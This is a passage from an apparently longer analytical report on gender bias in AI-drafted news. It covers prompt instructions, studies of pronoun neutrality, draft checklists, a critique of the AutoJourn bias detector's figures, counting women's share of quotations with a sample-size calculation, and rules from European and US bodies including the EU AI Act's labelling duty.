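An editor can correct bias before the model writes, in the instructions, in the draft, and over the following months by counting who appeared in the published stories. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence in a newsroom. Most of the evidence for the individual steps comes from fiction, medicine or political news, so an editor should check that each step works on the newsroom's own stories.

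### Supplying the people and the facts

Before asking for a draft of the outbreak story, the reporter should give the model a list of everyone involved, with each person's name, job, part in the events and exact words. If the list includes Anna Lind as the person who ran the vaccine trial, the model doesn't have to fill in that detail itself. The evidence that such a list helps is indirect. Models given only a headline often produced a different balance of men and women from the original article. In Steen and Markert's gender-swap test, where the source articles supplied the people, models showed no clear preference for naming men or women.

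The list can't fix the reporter's choice of sources. If the reporter spoke only to four men, the model has nobody else to quote. The reporter should then find a qualified woman themselves and phone her, because models gave less accurate suggestions when researchers asked them for female experts only.

The speakers' genders can also affect which points a model selects from the list. When a story has more speakers than the article has room for, the editor can replace their names with labels such as "Speaker A, epidemiologist" while the model decides which points matter most, then restore the names for the writing. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested a similar idea in emergency medicine. When only the patient's gender changed, Gemini 3 Flash changed its decision in 11.7% of cases. Removing names, ages and genders reduced that to 0.5%, and reduced GPT-4.1 Nano's rate from 9.9% to 4.8%. Both models became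 slightly less accurate, perhaps because they no longer had the patients' ages. A model choosing between quotations seldom needs the speakers' ages.

### Instructions about roles and wording

The results of adding "avoid gender bias" to the prompt are hard to predict. In 2024, *Detecting and Reducing Gender Bias in Spanish Texts* set out to update the headline test with GPT-4o and Mistral Large, but it used no headlines, no English and no human articles for comparison. The researchers asked each model in Spanish for 100-word texts about ten kinds of people, such as a firefighter, a nurse and a careful driver. They repeated each request ten times with each of four instructions, which produced 800 texts across the two models.

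The table shows the percentage of main characters who were women. The researchers sorted the ten subjects by whether people traditionally expect a man or a woman.

| Added instruction | Mistral, "male" subjects | Mistral, "female" subjects | GPT-4o, "male" subjects | GPT-4o, "female" subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 76% | 38% | 92% |
| Avoid gender bias | 50% | 50% | 74% | 90% |
| Treat men and women equally, avoiding traditional roles | 57% | 59% | 79% | 91% |
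| Use traditional roles | 32% | 60% | 76% | 90% |

When told to "avoid gender bias", Mistral got a seemingly perfect score of 50%, but it may not have written about men and women equally often. The researchers counted a text with no clear gender as half male and half female, so ten such texts would also score 50%. The example they print for this instruction describes a firefighter without giving a gender.

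GPT-4o went from putting too few women in traditionally male roles to putting too many, while the share of women in traditionally female roles hardly changed. Even the instruction to use traditional roles doubled the share of women in male roles, from about 38%. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT has strong internal filters that override instructions, but if it had ignored this instruction, the share would have stayed about the same. Perhaps any mention of gender made the model write about women.

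The researchers also scored wording with GenBit, a Microsoft tool that measures how strongly a text associates other words with male or female ones. They consider a Spanish text inclusive if it scores 0.6 or less.

| Added instruction | Mistral | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| Avoid gender bias | 1.43 | 0.88 |
| Treat men and women equally | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Use traditional roles | 1.01 | 0.85 |

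Asking for equal treatment helped Mistral most, while GPT-4o did best with no instruction. The instruction that balanced Mistral's characters gave it the worst wording score. The paper also concludes that both chatbots write with much less bias than humans do, but the researchers didn't measure any human writing.

Newer models overshoot too. When Kazemi and colleagues asked eight models for scripts with "diverse and balanced representation across genders", or told them not to default to a male lead, seven went too far towards women. Without these instructions, the genders GPT-5.1 gave its characters correlated at 0.45 with local people's views of who does each job. Asking for balance changed the correlation to −0.22, a slight tendency to reverse local expectations. A publisher aiming for equal numbers would want neither a high correlation nor a reversal. Telling the models to match real demographics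 avoided the overshoot but didn't reliably improve the match. The researchers didn't test an unrelated instruction, so some of the change could come from adding any instruction.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, a fairness instruction narrowed the gap between men and women for Gemini 3 Flash without reducing its accuracy. But it made two other models change their decisions in response to gender far more often. The rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% of cases for Mistral Small 3.2, and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano.

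An editor will probably do better with an instruction that a person can check, such as "Name everyone on this list and give each person's job. Mention age, looks or family only where the notes mark them as relevant." None of these studies tested an instruction like that on news. A newsroom could try it on 50 old stories, drafting each one three times, with no added instruction, with this one, and with an unrelated one such as a word limit. The third draft shows how much an instruction that has nothing to do with gender changes the text.

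### When neutral wording removes women

Models can also avoid bias, or seem to, by not giving people a gender. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt didn't state. In 23,800 stories, 57% of the animals were neutral ("it") or had no pronoun, 41% were male and 2% were female. Of the animals given a gender, 95% were male. The animal was male in 65% of GPT-5.1's stories, compared with 40% of the older GPT-4o's.

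The researchers compared the models with 1,327 people who had completed nearly the same story, and report that the models were six times less likely to write a female character. But the people only completed the version in which the animal goes to a river, while the models' average also includes versions with a farm, a kitchen and a store, so it is fairer to compare the river stories alone.

| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female |
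|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |
| Six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

In that comparison, the models were about a fifth as likely as people to write an animal as female. They also wrote fewer male animals, so neutral wording replaced both, but it replaced a much larger share of the females.

The researchers don't know why. They suspect that developers trained the models to use neutral wording as a safeguard against bias, which Walsh called "our hypothesis" (University of Washington, 2026). They tested only finished models, so the experiment can't show whether this is right. One of the six was OLMo 3, whose earlier training stages are public, so researchers could check whether neutral wording increases after fine-tuning. English speakers also call animals "it" anyway, and nearly half the people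 in the survey either did so or avoided pronouns altogether.

The figures don't apply to stories about people. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), models writing about workers in 25 occupations slightly over-represented women. In news, a model that avoids gendered words could still change "Anna Lind said she had stopped the trial early" to "The epidemiologist had stopped the trial early". The new sentence is accurate, but a reader who pictures epidemiologists as men will keep doing so. Neutral words suit groups and people whose gender the reporter doesn't know. For everyone else, the draft should keep the name and pronoun.

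### Checking the draft

The person checking the draft should have the reporter's list beside it and look for specific faults:

- Someone on the list is missing from the draft, or has lost a quotation or job title.
- The draft contains a person, quotation or fact that isn't in the notes.
- It mentions someone's looks, age or family, or calls her the "first woman" to do something, without a reason in the story.
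- In a report of violence, it leaves out the attacker although the police have named one.

Asking "Is this article sexist?" works much less well. When Wessel and colleagues had people rate articles for gender bias, raters using the same definition agreed little more often than they would have by chance. Two editors are more likely to agree on whether Lind is in the draft. The second item on the list also catches invented quotations and other ordinary mistakes.

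The check is weaker if the person doing it also wrote the draft with the model, because they may have picked up the model's slant without noticing, as students did in Hossain and colleagues' study. A colleague who hasn't seen the model's suggestions is a safer choice.

### Software that flags and rewrites sentences

A newsroom with hundreds of drafts a day may want software to check them. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, July 2026) presents a system that writes news, flags biased sentences and offers replacements. GPT-4o first extracts opposing opinions from a Reddit discussion, merges them into a summary and expands it into an article. A classifier then estimates the probability that each sentence is biased, and a second one identifies the type of bias, such as political or racial. When the user clicks a button, a smaller language model rewrites the flagged sentences. If the result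 still looks biased, a GPT model tries again.

The main classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a language model that developers often adapt for sorting text. This version was trained on BABE, a collection of English news sentences that experts labelled as biased or unbiased. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022) describes the original 3,700 sentences, each labelled by five or eight experts. The rewriting models were trained on Wikipedia sentences that editors had made more neutral.

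*To Bias or Not to Bias* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2025) reports that the detector scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) reports a score of 0.85 in a later test. The first paper says that the team trained the detector on all of BABE, so the test that produced the higher score may have included sentences the detector had already seen.

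The later paper's false positive rate of 15.6% seems to be a miscalculation. It matches 37 false alarms divided by the 237 sentences selected for closer study, but 100 of those were biased, and the rate should be calculated from unbiased sentences only. The paper's other figures imply that the full test had about 441 unbiased sentences, so the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of them. It missed about 20% of the biased ones. With a false positive rate of 8%, a 40-sentence article with no bias would get about three flags.

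The detector relies heavily on loaded words such as "boasted", "bloated" and "dubious". Ghosh found that it relied on the same kinds of words whether it was right or wrong, and warns that it flags neutral reporting too often. It can also miss gender bias, because a sentence can be sexist without containing a loaded word. It would probably miss the sentence about Anna Lind's children and warm smile. It would probably also miss the summary that quoted only the health minister, because it reads one sentence at a time and can't detect that Lind spoke too.

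AutoJourn reports that rewriting reduced bias by 82–85%, or 91.5% with the GPT model as a backup. These figures measure the drop in the probability of bias that the system's own detector assigned to the sentences. Deleting a word that raises this probability counts as reducing bias, even if readers wouldn't find the rewrite fairer. In one example, the system removed "contentious" from a sentence about trade sanctions. The researchers didn't ask readers to judge the rewrites and reported no test on gender.

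Rewriting can make coverage of women worse. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to tone down headlines and summaries of opinion columns from the left-leaning broadcaster MSNBC. One set of instructions allowed the passive voice if it made the text seem less biased. The passive might make a column about taxes more measured, but in a report of a man killing his wife it hides the killer, and Italian readers assigned attackers less responsibility when reports used passive verbs. The study also found that models overestimate how well their own edits work, which is a good reason not to have a model approve its own corrections.

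AutoJourn could still help an editor find emotive wording, and it shows each change before the user accepts it. For gender bias, a simpler program that compares the names in the draft with those on the reporter's list would be more useful, because it would detect that Lind was missing from the draft.

### Editing and keeping a record

When the checker finds a fault, the editor should correct it from the notes. If the draft has dropped Lind, the editor restores her name, job and quotation. Asking the model to "add more women" or "make this neutral" can lead to the overshoot and vague wording described above. A new draft may also contain new errors, so someone has to check it too.

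The newsroom should save the notes, the instructions, the model's name and version, the first draft and the published article. No study here shows that keeping such a record reduces bias by itself, but it does show where women disappear. Suppose a newspaper adds up 100 stories:

| Stage | People | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters' notes | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| First drafts | 300 | 105 | 35% |
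| Published articles | 310 | 121 | 39% |

The drafts show a loss of five points, but the published articles show a loss of only one because the editors corrected the rest by hand. Anyone who counted only the published articles would conclude that the model was fair. If the newspaper then cut back on checking, the full five-point loss would reach its readers.

### Counting published articles

Even careful checks of single articles can miss a small, steady loss, so the newsroom also needs a count over time. Canada's Gender Gap Tracker, a large public example, counts the quotations from women and men in news articles. Informed Opinions, a non-profit that promotes women's voices in the media, runs it with Simon Fraser University.

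The June 2026 analysis of its data, *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News*, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The researchers sorted the articles by topic and by the region they covered, which gave 165 series of yearly figures. Topic mattered more than region to women's average share of quotations. When the researchers grouped the yearly figures by that share, the largest group, with 84% of the figures, averaged 25%. A second group, largely health and culture stories, averaged 31%, and a third, with only four figures, all from 2020, averaged 19%.

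The researchers classed 86.1% of the series as persistently low with no trend, 7.9% as improving and 6.1% as volatile. None got worse. But a series counted as improving only if it rose by more than one percentage point a year, so one rising at the recent worldwide pace for news websites, about 0.4 points a year, would have counted as flat. The overall spread of women's shares hardly moved between 2019 and 2024, which is stronger evidence of stagnation.

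A newsroom copying this method should decide how to average. The researchers calculated women's share for each article and then took the mean, so short articles count as much as long ones. If one article has a single quotation, from a woman, and another has ten, one of them from a woman, the mean is 55%, although women supplied only two of the 11 quotations, or 18%. It is worth publishing both figures, because the mean describes the average article but doesn't show women's share of all quotations.

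A change in the mix of topics can also look like bias. Suppose health and culture make up 30% of a website's stories, and women give 31% of the quotations in those stories and 25% in the rest. Women's overall share of quotations is 26.8%. If the website starts using AI to produce many more business and crime stories, and health and culture drop to 10% of the total, women's overall share falls to 25.6%, even though their share within each group of stories hasn't changed.

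Journalists can also do the counting themselves, as teams in the BBC's 50:50 Project do, so that they see the results of their own decisions. Because teams join voluntarily, less willing newsrooms might not make the same progress. The Swiss media company Ringier instead uses software in its EqualVoice project to measure how visible women and men are in its articles, so it can cover far more stories than people could count. Neither approach isolates the effect of AI unless the newsroom also records which articles a model helped to write.

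Software that counts references to men and women has more trouble outside English. In English, a program can find most of these references by looking for names, pronouns and a few words such as "mother". In Spanish, a word's grammatical gender doesn't always match the person's. *La víctima* ("the victim"), for example, is feminine even when the victim is a man. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) therefore uses an LLM to do the counting. A newsroom that does the same should have a person check a sample, because the LLM could also be biased.

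### How many articles the count needs

Suppose women are 29% of the people in a website's articles, and the editor wants to know if the share falls to 26% after the website starts using a model. The number of people to count in each period, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 0.05 cutoff, is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.29 and *p*₂ is 0.26. The 1.96 comes from the cutoff and the 0.84 from the 80% chance:

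*n* = 7.84 × (0.2059 + 0.1924) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,470

With two people per article, that is about 1,735 articles each before and after the change. But the formula assumes that each person's gender is independent of the others', and people in the same article tend to be the same gender. For example, both people in a report on a men's football match will probably be men. If the gender correlation between people in the same article is *r*, and each article has *m* people, the editor has to multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With two people and a correlation of 0.2, that means 20% more articles.

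| Fall in women's share | People per period | Articles, if people are independent | Articles, with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% to 26% | 3,470 | 1,735 | 2,080 |
| 29% to 24% | 1,220 | 610 | 730 |
| 29% to 19% | 280 | 140 | 170 |

A website that publishes 20 AI-assisted articles a day would need about three and a half months of articles from before the change, and as many from after it, to detect a three-point fall. The same minister may appear in dozens of those articles, which makes them even less independent and increases the number needed. Elections and sports seasons can also shift the figures, so the two periods should cover the same time of year.

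A small newspaper may never publish enough stories for this test. It can get an answer sooner by using its saved records to compare each draft with the notes it was based on. The notes and the draft share the same topic and the same people available to quote, so differences between stories no longer obscure what the model did.

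## Setting rules for news organisations and platforms

A newspaper can voluntarily compare its drafts with its notes and count the people in its stories. Rules matter for publishers unwilling to do this, and for the platforms and developers whose models serve many newsrooms at once. Most existing rules call for human oversight and openness with readers. Few mention gender, and none of those described below sets a standard for how often AI-generated news should name or quote women.

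### International guidelines and charters

The most detailed guidance comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. In November 2023, one of its committees adopted the *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism* (2024). The guidelines are advice for news organisations, technology companies, platforms and governments, and nobody can fine a publisher for ignoring them.

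Under the guidelines, a news organisation should make one person, typically the editor-in-chief, accountable for its AI tools. It should assess a tool's risks, including discrimination, before adopting it and keep checking for biases afterwards. It should act against stereotypes in training data, although the committee accepts that publishers often have no influence over how a supplier trains its model.

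The guidelines mention women in their advice on hiring, on the grounds that who is on staff can affect what AI produces. That may be true, but hiring is an indirect remedy, and having a female editor made no noticeable difference in Shor and colleagues' study of newspapers.

A small newsroom will find the annex more useful, because it lists questions to ask a supplier before signing a contract. They cover whether the supplier checked its training data for bias, what it did about any problems, and whether anyone has checked the model itself and with which benchmarks. An editor should add a question about the actual task. It should ask how often the model drops the main person from a summary when only that person's gender changes, and the supplier should answer with a figure rather than a general assurance.

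The committee also wants suppliers to give ample warning before they change a product, because small changes can have large effects on a newsroom. An editor could require this warning in the contract and rerun the gender-swap test before using the new version to write anything for publication.

The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism is shorter and more general, and none of its ten principles is about gender. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, published it with 16 partners on 10 November 2023, according to *EFJ and 16 partners support Paris Charter on AI and Journalism* (2023), an announcement by the European Federation of Journalists. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa chaired the commission that wrote it. MediaPost's *Reporters Without Borders Issues Charter On AI And Journalism* lists some of the principles, including that people must remain central to editorial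 decisions and that the media must help the public tell authentic content from synthetic.

The charter binds only organisations that adopt it. The publishers' association WAN-IFRA (2023) took part in the discussions but declined to endorse the final text because of "specific concerns from publishers", which its announcement did not describe.

### Press councils and unions

Press councils can go further than charters, because many of them hear complaints. The British regulator Impress is the most explicit about gender. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it warns publishers that AI models pick up biases based on race or gender and can over-represent some groups and under-represent others. It also tells them that AI content must not perpetuate stereotypes. Unequal representation and stereotyping are close to the two faults an auditor looks for.

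Impress can enforce its Standards Code, which requires a person to review AI content for accuracy before publication, but it can't enforce that note. A publisher that has considered the note may still find it easier to defend itself against a complaint. The note also recommends recording the tool, the prompt and the person who approved the text when a story is controversial. A newsroom that saves its notes and drafts would already have most of this information.

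Most British national newspapers that have joined a regulator belong to IPSO. Steigenberger, its standards policy officer, writes in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the Editors' Code applies to all published content, whatever tools produced it. An editor therefore can't excuse a breach by blaming the model. The code bars prejudicial or pejorative references to an individual's sex. In 2023, IPSO upheld a complaint under that clause about Jeremy Clarkson's column in The Sun on the Duchess of Sussex.

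But the clause protects individuals, not women as a group. Anna Lind might have a case if a summary insulted her, but she would have none under this clause if the summary left her out. The committee that writes the code took public suggestions until 10 April 2026, and the law firm Wiggin expected AI to be among the subjects that would get more attention.

Elsewhere, some rules are much stricter than others. Cyprus's press ethics committee updated its code in August 2025 to require human oversight at every stage of reporting and to bar journalists from using AI as a primary source, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI cannot replace human journalists, rules confirm* (2025). By contrast, the Press Council of South Africa's *Guidance note on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers only advice and rules out complaints based on it. In Switzerland, the main publishing groups, the public broadcaster and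 the national news agency have backed a national code of conduct that aims to promote transparency, copyright protection and public trust, according to Digital Watch's *Swiss media groups launch responsible AI journalism framework*.

Journalists' unions have focused on jobs, copyright and responsibility. In June 2024, the International Federation of Journalists (IFJ) adopted recommendations under which AI output doesn't count as journalism unless a person has checked it. London Freelance Branch's *A call to action on ‘artificial intelligence’* reproduces the clause that makes a qualified or experienced journalist ultimately responsible for each published work. In 2025, the IFJ also warned of bias and stereotypes in AI output, according to Creatives Unite's *World Press Freedom Day*.

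In its resolutions, the European Federation of Journalists (2026) cites Amnesty International's view that the market power of the big technology companies threatens rights including non-discrimination. A union can press an employer to follow such statements, but readers cannot invoke them.

### Newsroom policies

A newsroom's own policy has one advantage over all of these because an editor can discipline someone for breaking it. The Guardian amended its editorial code in March 2026 to cover generative AI. Creative Brands' *The Guardian updates editorial code to define clear rules for generative AI* reports that the code requires human oversight, openness with readers and a senior editor's approval for significant uses.

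The Guardian's older rules on discrimination are more relevant to stereotypes. An earlier revision, quoted in MediaPost's *‘The Guardian’ Updates Its Editorial Code*, told journalists to leave out a person's age, sex or gender identity "unless genuinely relevant to the story". That comes close to the check an editor needs for AI drafts. But the quoted list doesn't include looks or family, so a journalist could follow it exactly and still let through "a mother of two with a warm smile".

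The Associated Press told its staff in August 2023 to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as "unvetted source material". Under this rule, reporters have to check each claim against their notes. This catches invented quotations, but a reporter who confirms every sentence in a summary may still not ask who has been left out.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirement | Gender | How a breach would show |
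|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe guidelines | Nobody, legally | Risk assessment and continuing checks for bias | Names women in advice on hiring | Only if the publisher releases its checks |
| Paris Charter | Organisations that adopt it | Human control of editorial decisions | Not among its ten principles | Public criticism |
| IFJ recommendations | Nobody, legally | A journalist answers for each work | Later warning about stereotypes | A union raises it with the employer |
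| Impress AI note | Nobody, though the code behind it binds members | Human review before publication | Yes, including under-representation | A complaint under the main code |
| Editors' Code (IPSO) | Member publishers | Same standards whatever the tool | Yes, for insults to individuals | A complaint to IPSO |
| Guardian code | Guardian journalists | Oversight and senior approval | Yes, in a general rule on personal details | An editor or reader notices |

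Nearly all these rules rely on someone noticing a fault in a particular article. If a model's drafts included 5% fewer women than the reporters' notes, readers could not see that any rule had been broken. A publisher could fix this by adding a sentence to its policy, such as: "Each quarter we compare 100 AI drafts with the notes behind them and publish the share of women in both." Anyone could then check whether the publisher had done so.

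### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it isn't mainly about bias in news. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to examine their data for bias, but writing news is not on the high-risk list. Article 50, on transparency, matters more to newsrooms. Since 2 August 2026, it has required publishers to tell readers when they use AI to write or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless an exception applies.

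The European Commission (2026) gives an example similar to the council meeting in its guidelines on the article. A newspaper's website carries an AI summary of a journalist's story about a town council's decision. The newspaper must label the summary clearly, where readers will see the label without looking for it.

It can leave the label off if it meets two conditions:

- **Human review or editorial control.** Someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text, or a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject it. Fact-checking is the minimum for human review. A spelling check, a review by another AI system or a policy that nobody applies is not enough.
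- **Editorial responsibility.** A person or company takes legal responsibility for publishing the text and makes its identity and contact details easy to find.

The exception no longer applies if AI changes the substance after the editor has signed off. A newspaper could lose it without realising if software shortens an article for the app after the editor has approved it.

The exception does little for women whom a summary leaves out. Suppose an editor checks "Health minister Paul Berg said the outbreak had passed its peak" against the original article. The sentence is true, so the newspaper can publish it without a label, even though it omits Anna Lind. The editor would notice her absence by comparing the speakers as well as the facts, but the guidelines don't include that check.

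The rule on text mostly does not cover news summaries from chatbots, because the Commission treats a summary that only the person who asked for it can see as unpublished. Nobody has to label or review such a summary, but the chatbot's developer must still make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

The rule for pictures is stricter, because a publisher must label a deepfake even if a person has reviewed it. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image of existing people, places or events that people would mistake for authentic. Simple background extensions usually don't count as deepfakes. An EU broadcaster that now aired a picture like the one of Georgie Purcell, with her body and clothes changed, would very probably have to label it, though using the original photograph would be better.

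The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes postponed other deadlines but kept the August date for Article 50, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Developers must add machine-readable marks to AI output so that software can detect it. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that those with systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to comply. That deadline has also passed.

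In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts. The code offers an optional EU icon for labels and adds no duties to those in the law, but signing it makes it easier to show compliance. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that established news organisations can still use the exception by applying their existing editorial procedures. Neither the law nor the code directs them to change those procedures to look for stereotypes.

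National authorities enforce most of these rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* warns that authorities in different countries may interpret the law differently. A breach is hard to spot from outside, because an unlabelled story may have been written by a person, written by AI and reviewed, or written by AI and published unlawfully without review. To find out who reviewed it, the authority would have to ask the publisher. A newsroom that has kept its first draft and the editor's changes can answer easily.

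### What a label can do about stereotypes

Readers can learn from a label how a newspaper produced a text, but not what is wrong with the text or whom it leaves out. The experiments on warnings and AI labels also gave little reason to think that a general notice would protect readers from stereotypes.

The law could even make coverage slightly worse at some publishers. A label costs almost nothing, while paying someone to review 200 summaries a day is expensive. A website could sack its reviewers, label everything and still comply with Article 50, but more of the model's faults would reach its readers. Other publishers might pay for reviews to avoid the labels, if they fear that labels will put readers off. The rule is too new for anyone to know which effect is larger.

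Labels could be more useful to auditors than to readers. Someone who wants to compare women's share in AI and human articles first has to know which are which, and US newspapers, for example, have seldom disclosed it. But the exception for reviewed text makes labelled articles a poor sample. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 AI summaries. Editors review 800 of them and restore most of the missing women, which leaves women's share 1 point below the originals. The other 200 go out with labels and a shortfall of 5 points. The true average shortfall is:

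(800 × 1 + 200 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 1.8 points

An auditor who counted only the labelled summaries would report 5 points, nearly three times the correct figure. The machine-readable marks could solve this, since developers have to add them whether or not an editor later reviews the text. But a reporter who retypes or heavily edits a draft may remove them.

A more specific label might also help readers. A newspaper could print "The full article also quotes Anna Lind, epidemiologist, and two others" under an AI summary, with a link. Software could produce that line by comparing the names in the two texts. Readers would see the name even if they didn't follow the link, though nobody appears to have tested whether they would follow it.

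### Platforms and AI developers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. After the Commission designates a service, its owner must assess the service's "systemic risks" every year, take reasonable steps to reduce them, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on the results. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and media pluralism, and harm related to gender-based violence. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

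The DSA mentions gender but doesn't name stereotyped news as a risk, which leaves room for two readings. A platform could argue that a two-point drop in women's share of the people in its summaries is too small to be systemic. A regulator could answer that the drop is systemic because the same model repeats it across millions of summaries.

No published risk assessment or audit appears to measure how often a platform's AI answers or news summaries stereotype women or leave them out. A useful assessment would give the model version, the number of pairs in a gender-swap test, the size and direction of the difference in each language, and what the company changed as a result. Outsiders can't tell from a list of safeguards, or from a general statement that generative AI can produce biased content, whether a platform tested its summaries and found no bias or never tested them.

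The DSA suggests labels as a way to reduce risks. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this measure covers realistic fakes whether or not AI made them and applies to the platform that spreads them, while the AI Act's duty applies to whoever used AI to make them. A platform can have both roles, for example if it uses AI to make pictures for its own marketing and also hosts other people's pictures.

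UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, has a chapter on gender. It asks governments to make sure that stereotypes don't carry over into AI systems and to correct those that do. The Recommendation also asks governments to encourage the media to use AI ethically. Because it is addressed to governments, a newspaper or developer can't breach it. It is also not binding, and a government that does nothing faces little more than having to report its lack of progress.

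UN Women's 2026 proposals are also general. Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* (2026) reports that the agency wants safeguards and more diverse development teams, which it expects to catch bias while a system is still being designed. By the agency's figures, women make up 30% of the AI workforce. A regulator can't judge a company's summaries by who works there, though employing more women may be worthwhile for other reasons. The proposals, as Open Magazine describes them, don't specify a test, a threshold or an enforcer.

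*How AI Fails Women*, the Gender Equity Policy Institute's October 2026 report on AI in the US, argues that lawmakers have begun to act on sexual deepfakes but have largely missed the wider pattern of harm to women. The institute promises specific recommendations in its next report, meant to make such harm "measurable, auditable, contestable, and enforceable". For news, measurement matters most at the moment, because a gap has to be measured before anyone can audit or contest it.

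### The poll beside a report of a woman's death

In October 2023, Microsoft's news service republished a Guardian article about the death of Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach. A former boyfriend had killed her, and police had found her body at a school in Sydney. Next to the article, Microsoft's software placed an automated poll on whether readers thought she had died by murder, accident or suicide.

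Some readers blamed the Guardian's journalists, who had nothing to do with the poll. Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the Guardian had already asked the company not to apply experimental AI to its journalism. She asked for assurances that Microsoft would get the Guardian's approval before using such tools beside its articles, and that it would always tell users when AI had made something. Microsoft removed the poll, switched off automated polls on all news articles and said it was investigating.

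The poll turned a woman's violent death into a guessing game, and its options "accident" and "suicide" suggested that someone might not have killed her. News reports can have a similar effect when they describe an attack without mentioning the attacker. But the case can't show that the software treated women differently, since it might have produced the same poll about a man. It is better evidence about responsibility, because the Guardian had an editor for the article but none for the poll, and an earlier request to Microsoft had not prevented it.

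No EU rule would clearly have stopped it either. The Commission had not designated Microsoft Start under the DSA. Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't require labels on short texts that don't really convey facts, knowledge or opinions, and a poll question may well be one of these. A month later, a Council of Europe committee did adopt guidelines under which platforms should not interfere with news content. A publisher that licenses its articles can turn that advice into a contract term, with a payment due if the platform breaks it.

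The fault in this case was visible, and a large publisher with access to Microsoft's president complained about it. When an AI summary leaves out the epidemiologist in a regional newspaper's story, the omission is not visible, and the newspaper has no such access.

### The case against regulation

Many journalists would object to any law about how the news portrays women, including some who want the portrayal to improve. A state that can fine a newspaper for biased coverage of a female minister can use the same power to protect ministers from criticism. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked, because editors have the right to choose what to print. A law requiring a certain share of female sources would probably fail for the same reason.

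A regulator that fined publishers for individual sexist articles would also be relying on judgments as unreliable as those in Wessel and colleagues' study. Publishers might respond to the fines by avoiding stories about women altogether.

Others worry about cost and about losing the benefits of AI. In the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* (2025), international experts on free expression noted that AI search and translation can give people easier access to reliable information. The International Press Institute's *IPI General Assembly Resolution* (2025) says that AI can make journalism more sustainable if newsrooms use it responsibly. A small newspaper that can only afford to cover council meetings by using AI might stop covering them if it also had to pay for an annual audit, and the women who spoke at those meetings would then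 get no coverage.

These are good arguments against rules on content, but weaker ones against rules on measurement. Under a 2014 law, France's broadcasting regulator monitors how television and radio represent women, and broadcasters supply it with figures. Channels still choose their own guests, but viewers can see the figures. Rules can also apply to the companies that sell the models, which leaves editors free and spares small newspapers most of the cost. Even requiring only a count puts some pressure on editors, so a state that does this should let publishers explain their figures and shouldn't set a target.

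The US government objects for a different reason, arguing that efforts to remove bias introduce it. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. The White House budget office issued purchasing rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. The order appears to remain in force.

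It doesn't bind newspapers, or developers that sell nothing to the government. But a developer is unlikely to maintain two versions of a model if one will do, so a change made for federal buyers could also reach newsrooms.

The worry behind the order has some support. Kazemi and colleagues found that instructions to balance the genders can overshoot, and a picture that added women to an all-male parliament of 1850 would mislead readers. But adding women can also make a report more accurate, as when three women spoke at a meeting and the summary names only one. A gender-swap test fits both principles, since it checks whether a model treats people who differ only in gender the same way. The order also allows a model to produce ideological content when a user asks for it, so it gives editors no reason to drop an instruction to name everyone on the reporter's list.

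The order also strengthens the press-freedom argument. UNESCO wants governments to correct stereotypes in AI, while the US government wants to stop developers from making corrections it considers wrong. If a law bans "biased" output without defining it, each new government can change what the ban means. Publishing the results of a stated test is safer, because people who disagree about the right share of women can still agree that 15 of every 100 people a model named were women.

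### Choosing among the options

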